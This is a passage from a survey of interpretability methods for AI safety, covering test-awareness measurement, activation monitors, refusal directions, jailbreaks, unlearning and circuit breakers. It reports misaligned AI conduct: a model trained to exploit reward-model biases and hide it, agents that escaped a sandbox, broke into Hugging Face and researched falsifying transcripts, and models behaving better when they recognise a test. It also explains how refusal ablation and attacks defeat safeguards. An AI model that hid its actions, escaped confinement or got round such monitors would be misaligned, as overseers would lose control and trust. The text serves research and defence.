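The remaining check avoids part of this problem because it leaves the prompts unchanged. The researchers steered the model towards or away from a direction for the concept of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. Adding the direction and then reading it back shows mainly that the verbaliser can recognise it. Subtracting it is more informative, because a drop below the usual level suggests that ordinary runs already contained some of it. The evidence supports using the measured rates to compare tests, as the researchers recommend, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

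### An audit with a known answer

To run a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic staff had trained to be misaligned. Its training texts described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score responses during reinforcement learning. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

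Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this root cause without seeing any of the training data. Earlier tools, including a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text, didn't reliably help them do this. The sparse autoencoder had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions supplied that idea, but they didn't help the agents find significantly more of the habits.

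The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already held knowledge of the invented study, and it might have recalled the study instead of finding it in the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since either route uncovers the secret, but it weakens the result as evidence of what a particular activation contained. Success also depended on the layer. Systems trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in the other evaluations, mentioned particular biases but not the reward-model idea. When the agents could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the invented study, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

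### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Yang and colleagues used to compare pairs of safety-trained models, gives a ranked list of words instead of a paragraph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They calculate how a small change to an activation at position t would affect the final-layer activation at that position and every later one, t′. For each layer they average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

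J = E[ ∂x_final(t′) / ∂x(t) ]

To read an activation x, they compute

softmax( W · norm(Jx) )

where W is the model's output matrix and "norm" is its usual rescaling step. A word near the top of the list is one that the activation would, in an average context, make the model more likely to write now or later. J corrects for the way representations change between layers, which the output matrix alone does not.

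The lens averages a direction's effects across contexts, so it misses effects that cancel out. Suppose a change along some direction raises the score of "trick" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another. The lens records 2. If the change raises the score by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in the other, the lens records zero, even though the model uses the direction both times.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. Their stronger evidence comes from interventions. In one, they suppressed the J-space, their name for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few lens directions. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it did poorly on complex reasoning that it had to do internally.

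They also used the lens in safety tests. The lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output contained no such deliberation, and "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test. Ablating the representations of "fake" and "fictional" could bring out previously absent malicious behaviour. This links the recognition to the good behaviour, which counting descriptions cannot do, and gives a concrete case of the problem that Santos-Grueiro described in theory. In a training experiment, the researchers taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and ablating the related concepts largely undid the improvement.

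The words the J-lens lists can be ambiguous. "Trick" could mean that the model is planning a trick or that it has spotted one. A sentence from a natural language autoencoder would distinguish the two, but it might contain fabricated details. The basic J-lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some positions also contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. The revised J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It recovers intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, so readings from the original lens should be treated with some caution.

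The most prominent dispute has been about consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Axios reported in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) that their paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. The paper takes no position on subjective experience, but many readers took it to claim that Claude has experiences, a reading that Bergmann (2026) corrects in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find several close similarities to the human workspace, discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests. Anthropic was still revising its report while they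 wrote, partly in response to their questions.

Gurnee and colleagues concede that the parallel is partial. The brain's workspace sends information back through recurrent loops, whereas information moves through a language model's layers in one direction. It is also unclear whether concepts compete for the J-space as sharply as they are thought to compete in the brain. For safety purposes, an auditor only needs to know whether the words on the list predict what the model does, and whether changing the underlying representations changes its behaviour.

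### From full explanation to monitoring

These tools were a major reason for the change of priorities that Lindsey announced in December 2026. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved very hard, whereas turning activations into text was already giving usable results.

Demand for such results had also grown. AI systems, including Claude, had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which details of the situation had influenced it.

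Meanwhile, the text that models write was becoming a less complete record of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more of a task internally has less need to write out the steps, including those a monitor is looking for.

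Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. They look for misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't express, so they can catch problems that a text-only monitor would miss. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the published results suggest why. The tools' descriptions contain many false details. Counts of how often the model suspected it was being tested left out suspicions it had openly stated, and nobody knows how often the tools miss suspicions it doesn't state.

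Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute to run. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means writing about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. Running probes on every conversation takes far less compute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

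### Real episodes without an answer key

Audits find behaviour that laboratory tests seldom include. The Russian replies and the false macro variable arose in the training of large commercial models without anyone planting them, and engineers could trace the Russian replies to a fault in the data. Most of the probing experiments described earlier, by contrast, used small open models and behaviour that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

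An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the limits of investigating a model through text alone. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and its report doesn't mention activations. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. However, OpenAI judged that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Access to activations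 might have helped more to explain the incident than to stop it.

Real episodes have no known right answers to check findings against. The Haiku 3.5 benchmark has one because researchers built the secret in, but a deliberately planted secret may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident. The auditors' best substitute is independent evidence, such as the faulty data behind the Russian replies, but a model's suspicion that it is being tested leaves no comparable evidence.

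Outsiders also can't repeat the audits, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, but they can try the methods on open models. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, hosts natural language autoencoders that anyone can run, and the independent project *JLence* rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. Such work can test the methods, but only Anthropic can investigate whether Opus 4.6 privately suspected it was being tested.

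## Changing concepts inside a running model

An auditor who finds a concept in a model's activations still doesn't know whether the model uses it. To find out, the auditor can change the activations while the model runs, usually by steering along the concept's direction or ablating it, and see whether the output changes. Changing information the model doesn't use leaves the output the same, so an edit can distinguish used from unused information, which a probe can't do.

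### What a fair test needs

An edit can change a model's behaviour without working through the intended concept, since any large enough push disrupts a network. Researchers therefore compare it with a control edit of the same size. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports this comparison for image classifiers that base their predictions on units labelled with concepts such as "barber chair". When the researchers moderately strengthened the concepts that belonged in each picture, accuracy on one standard test set was 87.1%. With random edits of the same strength, accuracy was 81.1%. On a set of bird photographs, the figures were 83.2% and 53.5%. The researchers also measured how many errors each edit corrected and how much unintended damage it did.

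Random directions are a weak control in a language model. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a dot product of about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, with any direction chosen beforehand, so random steering has little effect on any particular concept. If a direction meant to represent harm outperforms random ones, it is not arbitrary, but it might still represent aggressive wording instead. Testing for this requires a second control direction, computed from text that is aggressive but harmless.

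The effect should also depend on the strength and sign of the steering coefficient a. Suppose a model refuses 30% of a mixed set of requests. If steering with a = 1 and a = 2 raises that to 40% and 60%, and a = −1 lowers it to 20%, the direction plausibly controls refusal. If a = 2 and a = −2 both lower it, the edit is probably just damaging the model.

Edits also need to be tested for side effects. If an edit makes a model write nonsense, the model stops refusing requests, which would look like success if only refusals were counted. A strong edit can also push activations to values that no ordinary text produces, and the model's behaviour is then poor evidence of how it normally works. An ablation that doesn't change the model's behaviour is hard to interpret too, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

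### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known causal result about safety training. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the paper identifies a direction that controls refusal. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, with little effect on their other abilities, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, with the direction added, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga replied that such information could be dangerous.

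Damage alone could explain why a model stops refusing, but it wouldn't produce a fluent refusal to discuss yoga. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models used the direction, but much weaker evidence about what the direction means. Steering might have made the model judge yoga to be harmful, or it might have forced a refusal, and the model then made up a reason for it.

Later work has cast doubt on the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises research that found whole cones of directions, each able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. The directions were distinct, but steering along any of them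 produced much the same trade-off between refusing more of the harmful requests and refusing more of the harmless ones.

Different directions can have the same effect if they share the component that later layers use. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine similarity of only 0.28, but steering along either has the same effect if later layers use only the first coordinate. The study's explanation is similar. Using sparse autoencoders, it found a core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, plus others that shape the style of each. A successful intervention therefore identifies one direction that works, and there may be many others.

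### Judging harm and refusing

Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed template tokens added after the request.

The informative cases were when a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activation at the end of the request tended to lie near those of other harmful requests, but its activation at the end of the prompt tended to lie near those of harmless requests it had accepted. The earlier activation seemed to reflect how harmful the request was, and the later one what the model was about to do.

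Differences in wording could explain part of that measurement. To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Steering along either direction made Llama and Qwen models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell the two apart by counting refusals. They then added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that classifies a request as harmful therefore has to give an agreeable answer.

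Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A reader of the researchers' post about the paper objected that "No" isn't a refusal here, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting the words that models use to refuse. Half of the result is therefore ambiguous, because if the direction promotes "No", the model would say "No" whether or not its judgement had changed. Neutral answer options such as "A" and "B" would remove this ambiguity. The other half is more convincing, because the harmfulness direction produced the opposite of a refusal word.

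The distinction matters because output-level safety training rewards refusals, and a model can learn to refuse without any change in how it judges requests. Zhao and colleagues found signs that attacks can change refusal without changing that judgment. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Aziz and colleagues' results in low-resource languages fit the same pattern, since models often answered requests that scored as harmful. In such cases the model needs a stronger connection between its concept of harm and its reply, rather than a better concept. *HARC*, a fine-tuning method from July 2026, tries to build that connection by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions.

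A monitor can also use the harmfulness signal directly. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard classifies a request by whether its activation lies nearer to the harmful or the harmless group. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Persuasion was one of Latent Guard's best cases, and the gap between the two was smaller overall.

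Harmfulness directions varied more between types of risk than refusal directions did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could explain why fine-tuning a model to accept one kind of unsafe request also makes it less safe on other kinds, since the training would alter a refusal mechanism that all types of risk share. They extend this explanation to emergent misalignment, but it fits less well there. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests, so a weakened refusal mechanism can't be the main reason they gave misaligned answers.

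### Does the direction carry over to other languages?

If the refusal direction were independent of wording, a direction computed in English should work in any language. Earlier work found that the direction transfers almost perfectly between languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests, but it included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

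Without any edit, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance in the other three languages.

| Language | Compliance before | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Ablation is harder to assess where the model already complies with nearly everything. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room for compliance each ablation used up:

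Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 99%, so Δ = 0.75 / 0.76, or 0.99. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik did much worse. Even when tested in their own languages, Tajik's direction had a Δ of zero and Bashkir's had −1.30. Bashkir's figure is a fall of about 16 points divided by a gap of only 12. When the gap is this small, small changes in compliance can produce large values of Δ.

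Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from about 24% to 72% (Δ = 0.63). Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

The angles between directions did not predict these effects well. The Bashkir and Tajik directions pointed well away from the English one, yet the English direction worked considerably well in both languages. One possible reason is that the Bashkir and Tajik directions were mostly noise. The difference between two groups is hard to estimate when they overlap, and the activations of harmful and harmless requests were barely separated in these languages. The separation score was 0.05 for Bashkir and 0.07 for Tajik, compared with 0.36 for English.

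This poor separation does not necessarily contradict Aziz and colleagues, who found that models usually detect harm in low-resource languages. Ivanova took the measurements near the end of the prompt, at the point best suited to extracting refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents its coming reply there, rather than its judgement of harm. A model that recognises harm in Tajik but is about to comply could therefore produce both results. These data are not enough to test that explanation, because the two studies also used different models and mostly different languages.

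### How the directions develop during training

In an exploratory post from May 2026, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. For every version, they computed a direction for each of seven categories of harm, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations, always using the same harmless prompts for comparison.

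The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of around 0.9 or higher even near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. A network with random weights has no concept of harm, so the separation must have come from the words themselves. On test prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, the AUC was between 0.6 and 0.8 early on and rose gradually during training. Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts, which keep a harmful prompt's structure but make its content harmless, brought the untrained network's AUC closest to chance. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control for any probe.

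The seven directions never merged into one. Violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed fairly close together, while privacy remained the furthest from the rest. Some of this arrangement was already visible in the random network, so part of it reflects shared vocabulary. All the directions shifted together between early pretraining, late pretraining and chat training, which suggests that broad changes in the model's activations moved them more than learning about any particular kind of harm did.

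To test causation, Maruyama and Pace steered the finished chat model with directions taken from six stages of training, at six strengths from −2 to 2. They counted both refusals and incoherent answers. Directions from late pretraining had modest effects of the expected sign, and those from any stage of chat training had much larger ones. The steerable direction therefore begins to form in pretraining, but later training either strengthens it or connects it to the reply. The experiment can't determine which, because the outcome was refusal, and the researchers acknowledge that refusal is only a proxy for harmfulness.

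### Concept Concentration

The edits described so far were used to test what a direction does. In *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study whether an edit can make a model safer. Their method, COCA, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They call an intervention faithful if it acts on the representations that actually encode the harmful concept. Such an intervention should erase the concept, so the model should resist unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak as well as attacks like those used to design the edit.

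In COCA, "erasing" is meant to stop the model from carrying an unsafe concept through to a harmful answer, whereas ablating the refusal direction makes models comply. Resistance to attacks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model that refused every request would resist every attack. The edit must also leave harmless uses intact.

Yang and colleagues argue that this is possible when a linear boundary separates cases where the concept is present from cases where it is absent. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, ablating d = (0.6, 0.8) moves both the harmful average, (4, 2), and the harmless average, (1, −2), to (1.6, −1.2).

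Once the averages coincide, a linear probe trained with the usual log loss can do no better than one that ignores the activation. Log loss is convex, so replacing each activation with its group's average can't increase a linear probe's expected loss. After the edit both groups have the same average, so with that replacement the probe would receive the same input for both and couldn't tell them apart. The edit leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged, so it removes nothing useful as long as harmless tasks don't depend on information along d.

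In the non-linear case, a concept can depend on a combination of facts. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 if a patient needs a medicine and −1 if it would poison them, and the second is 1 if the user wants to give the medicine and −1 if the user wants to withhold it.

| Request | Activation | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the needed medicine | (1, 1) | No |
| Withhold the poisonous one | (−1, −1) | No |
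| Give the poisonous one | (−1, 1) | Yes |
| Withhold the needed medicine | (1, −1) | Yes |

Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear method has nothing to remove. But as long as both coordinates remain, a non-linear classifier can separate the groups without error, because the product of the coordinates is −1 for every harmful request and 1 for every harmless one. Setting the second coordinate to zero would prevent any classifier from detecting the harm, but it would also remove the model's information about whether the user wants to give the medicine or withhold it.

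Yang and colleagues conclude that erasing a harmful concept without harming ordinary use is infeasible in the general non-linear setting. They are right that no method works for every arrangement of activations, but erasure doesn't always destroy the rest. If one part of an activation holds the concept and the remainder is statistically independent of it, keeping only the remainder erases the concept and loses nothing else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) likewise derives the conditions that the data must meet for perfect erasure to reach its theoretical limits. How much a safety edit must harm ordinary use therefore depends on the particular model's activations.

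COCA tries to change those activations so that a simple edit is enough. It rewrites the training data so that the model reasons before it answers. According to the conference summary, the model first identifies the concept behind a request, then evaluates whether it is harmful, and then responds. For the last request in the table, the model might write that the user wants to withhold a medicine the patient needs and that this would cause harm, and then refuse to help.

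To write that assessment, the model has to compute the combined judgement explicitly. In the example, this would add a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two. The harmful average would become (0, 0, −1) and the harmless average (0, 0, 1), so a linear edit could use the difference between them. Developers can then apply an existing intervention method to the retrained model.

Removing the third coordinate would leave the other two, from which a non-linear classifier could recover the harm, so the impossibility result still applies to COCA. COCA's success depends on whether the model's later layers rely on the new, concentrated representation or compute the combination again, which has to be tested empirically.

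Yang and colleagues report that COCA significantly reduced the success of both familiar attacks and new kinds of jailbreak, across several intervention methods and model architectures. The models still performed well at mathematics and programming. The breadth of the tests supports COCA, since an edit fitted to one attack's wording would probably not stop unfamiliar ones.

A lower attack success rate alone doesn't show that concentration is the cause. Training on the rewritten data is output-level training, and a model that writes out why a request is harmful may refuse more often because that explanation then influences its answer. If concentration is the cause, harmful and harmless activations should become easier to separate with a linear boundary, and the same linear edit should work better on a model trained with the rewritten data than on one trained with ordinary answers. Mathematics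 and programming questions are weak tests of side effects because few of them look dangerous. Harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, are more likely to reveal that a model has become too cautious.

### When a flexible map can find anything

Researchers could look for concepts with non-linear tools instead of retraining the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show why using these tools can make causal evidence worthless.

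Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. One task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A possible algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was introduced first or second, then outputs the other name. If researchers replace that variable with its value from a sentence where the first person gives, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi".

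The test makes the corresponding change in the network. A map φ converts the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. Researchers run the network on both sentences, copy those coordinates from the second run into the first, convert back with φ⁻¹ and let the first run finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

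Swapping a concept direction is a simple version of this. The average harmful request, (4, 2), has a harm score of 4 along the direction d from before. Replacing that score with the harmless score of −1 gives (4, 2) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, −2), which is the average harmless request. Here φ only rotates the axes. The definition of causal abstraction also allows maps that bend and fold the space in any reversible way.

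Sutter and colleagues prove that with such freedom, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
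- The network solves the task.

A sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can encode the algorithm's output after any swap and return an activation that makes the rest of the network produce that output. This can work even if the network never computes the algorithm's variable.

The experiments suggest that ordinary training can find such maps. Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters could not do the name task when given random weights, but the non-linear maps still reached 100% accuracy on them. The maps also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though less accurately. By contrast, maps restricted to rotations came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained larger model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task.

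A related experiment used a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the intermediate results were easy to find in the early layers but hard to find in the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so a claim about where a network computes something can depend on the type of map used.

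A linear map may miss concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map can find concepts that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much to restrict the map.

### Restricting the maps

The natural reply is that unrestricted maps should never have been allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the question of what a system computes is closely connected to the question of which interventions on it may count as evidence. On this view, the theorem shows that a claim such as "this model represents harm here" is incomplete unless we specify the kind of map involved, but it does not defeat causal abstraction.

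Restricting maps to linear ones has some empirical support. As of August 2025, the same paper reported no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causally active variable non-linearly, although some variables need several linear dimensions. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use clearly non-linear codes. Most researchers have searched with linear tools, so the absence of examples in large models is weaker evidence than it looks.

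A theoretical argument also supports using linear maps. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) models concepts as hidden variables behind a text and shows that, under assumptions it describes as mild, a language model's activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text. If real models meet these assumptions, linear maps are the right place to start, though the approximation could still be poor for particular concepts, such as harm.

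Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Their results also suggest two checks. The first is to run the same search on a network with random weights, because if the method finds the concept there, the concept comes from the method and not the network. The second is to test the map on material that shares no details with the training examples. When the researchers tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy collapsed, which showed that the maps had partly memorised their training examples.

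Edits along the refusal and harmfulness directions are among the most restricted maps possible, since each can move an activation only along one fixed line. The theorem therefore does little to undermine the finding that these directions affect behaviour. It matters more for safety methods that learn a flexible edit from examples, because such an edit could add the desired behaviour to the model while appearing to uncover a concept the model already had.

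## Training with a loss on internal representations

Steering and ablation affect a model only while someone edits its activations. Training with a representation loss changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts without further edits. Two influential safety methods from 2024 used such losses to keep a model from using dangerous material internally, regardless of how a user phrased the request.

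### Misdirection and circuit breakers

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of knowledge useful in building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

RMU needs one collection of hazardous texts to forget and another of ordinary texts to retain. Let x be the activation at a chosen layer of the model in training, and x₀ the activation of a frozen copy on the same text. Before training starts, developers pick a random direction u of length 1 and a constant c. Training then minimises

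E_forget ‖x − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖x − x₀‖²

The first term pulls activations on every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. The second, weighted by α, keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. If u = (0, 1) and c = 10, a hazardous text with the activation (4, 2) adds 4² + 8² = 80 to the loss. A hazardous text with the activation (0, 10) adds nothing, and later layers receive the same activation for every hazardous text that has reached that point. In the first tests, RMU brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, with little effect on general ability.

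Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied a related idea to harmful answers. On text in which a model complies with a harmful request, their loss is

max(0, cos(x, x₀))

where cos is the cosine similarity, equal to 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On harmless text, the loss is the distance ‖x − x₀‖, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two. Suppose the frozen copy's activation on a harmful answer is (3, 4). An activation of (4, 3) gives a loss of 0.96, and turning it to (4, −3) brings the loss to zero. Because the training text contains harmful answers already under way, the loss acts in the middle of a response, where Qi and colleagues found ordinary safety training to be weak.

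In the original tests, circuit breakers cut the success of many kinds of attack, including kinds absent from the training data, and largely preserved the models' abilities. When Zou and colleagues left the examples that preserve normal refusals out of the harmless set, the models became more robust but less capable. They also gave the models the opening of a harmful answer and compared activations before and after training. The activations had changed direction as intended, but they had often become much longer too, even though the loss term for harmful text does not depend on length.

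Later that year, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that the original evaluation had overestimated the method's robustness. After a few changes to one of that evaluation's attacks, its success rate against circuit-breaker models reached 100%. The attack alters the numbers that represent the input tokens, which requires control of the model, and Schwinn notes that the result may not carry over to attackers who can only write prompts. It does show that the models could still behave harmfully after the training.

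Both losses define their target by a set of texts rather than by a concept, so a model can lower them by detecting anything that separates that set from the other set, such as technical vocabulary. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that RMU perturbs the whole activation regardless of which features carry the hazardous knowledge, even when harmless knowledge shares some of those features.

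### Hidden or removed?

A model that scores low on hazardous questions may have lost the knowledge, or something may be preventing it from answering. Shone and Dunlap examined this in November 2026 using publicly available unlearned models and the cybersecurity part of the WMDP questions. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

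As part of their evidence, Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of having it choose the letter A, B, C or D as the usual test does. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the models had scored close to 25% on the usual test.

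The evidence is stronger for these 14 models than for the other nine. A model that ranks the right answer first on most questions it used to answer correctly almost certainly retains some of the knowledge. If a model fails this test, it may have lost the knowledge or may retain it in a form that is harder to detect. Even a positive result needs a baseline, because a model that was never trained on the subject can rank the right answer first when its wording is more natural than that of the wrong ones.

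How the methods hide knowledge also bears on whether they target a concept. Shone and Dunlap describe the unlearning that generalised best as working like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text sets off a disruption of the model's later computation. 凤凰网 reports that these methods looked most successful on the ordinary test. With several others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and lose its lead shortly before the output. A loss defined by two sets of text would be expected to produce the backdoor-like trigger, since the model learns when to fail, which requires recognising the subject but not forgetting it.

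Other tests of unlearning have had similar results. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared removal across 174 combinations of language and script, and found that facts unlearned in one language remained considerably accessible in some others. Paraphrases also exposed gaps, and the paper suggests that the methods it tested suppress access to a fact through particular syntax more than they suppress its meaning. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study which similarly found that success on standard forgetting tests did not ensure that a model would resist attempts to recover the information.

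Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for an internal measure that separates suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. They paired each question about a topic with a version that hides the topic's identity, and subtracted the activations:

Δ = h(question) − h(anonymous version)

If the model has learned the topic, these differences should point in similar directions. The researchers divided the questions into ten batches, averaged Δ within each batch and rescaled each average to length 1. They then measured the mean squared distance between the resulting directions. The squared distance is 0.4 for (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 2 for two perpendicular directions.

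In ten models from three families, the distance was on average 1.2 lower for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about authors invented for a benchmark. Knowledge may not fully explain this gap, because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. The questions about invented authors have no common subject like this, so their differences might scatter even in a model trained on facts about those authors.

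Peleg and colleagues also found that their measures could distinguish RMU from unlearning methods that train on outputs, even when the models' answers were equally poor. This confirms that models can fail equally for different internal reasons. But scattered activations after RMU are poor evidence of forgetting, because RMU's loss disrupts activations directly and the measures may only be detecting that disruption.

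Such measures need models whose knowledge is known in advance. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes three kinds of reference model, in which a set of facts is present, absent, or provably present but suppressed. It uses facts whose answers are single tokens, so that probes, output behaviour and the logit lens (which applies a model's output step to intermediate activations) all measure the same thing. The internal tests disagreed with one another on real unlearning methods, so no single internal test can settle whether unlearning has removed a fact.

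### LASA: finding the layer where meaning dominates

*LASA* (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment; Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a model use a concept it already has, whereas unlearning tries to make a concept unavailable. It addresses the gap in refusals, described earlier, between widely used languages and languages with little training text. Its premise is that a model's middle layers represent a request's meaning in much the same way whatever its language, while safety training mostly affects processing tied to the languages of the training data.

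The first step is to find the layer where meaning outweighs language most strongly. The researchers translate a set of requests, record their activations and group them in two ways, by request and by language. For either grouping, the silhouette score of an activation x is

s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from x to the other members of its own group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are tight and far apart. Averaging over all activations gives S_meaning for the grouping by request and S_language for the grouping by language. The chosen layer is the one that maximises

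S_meaning − S_language

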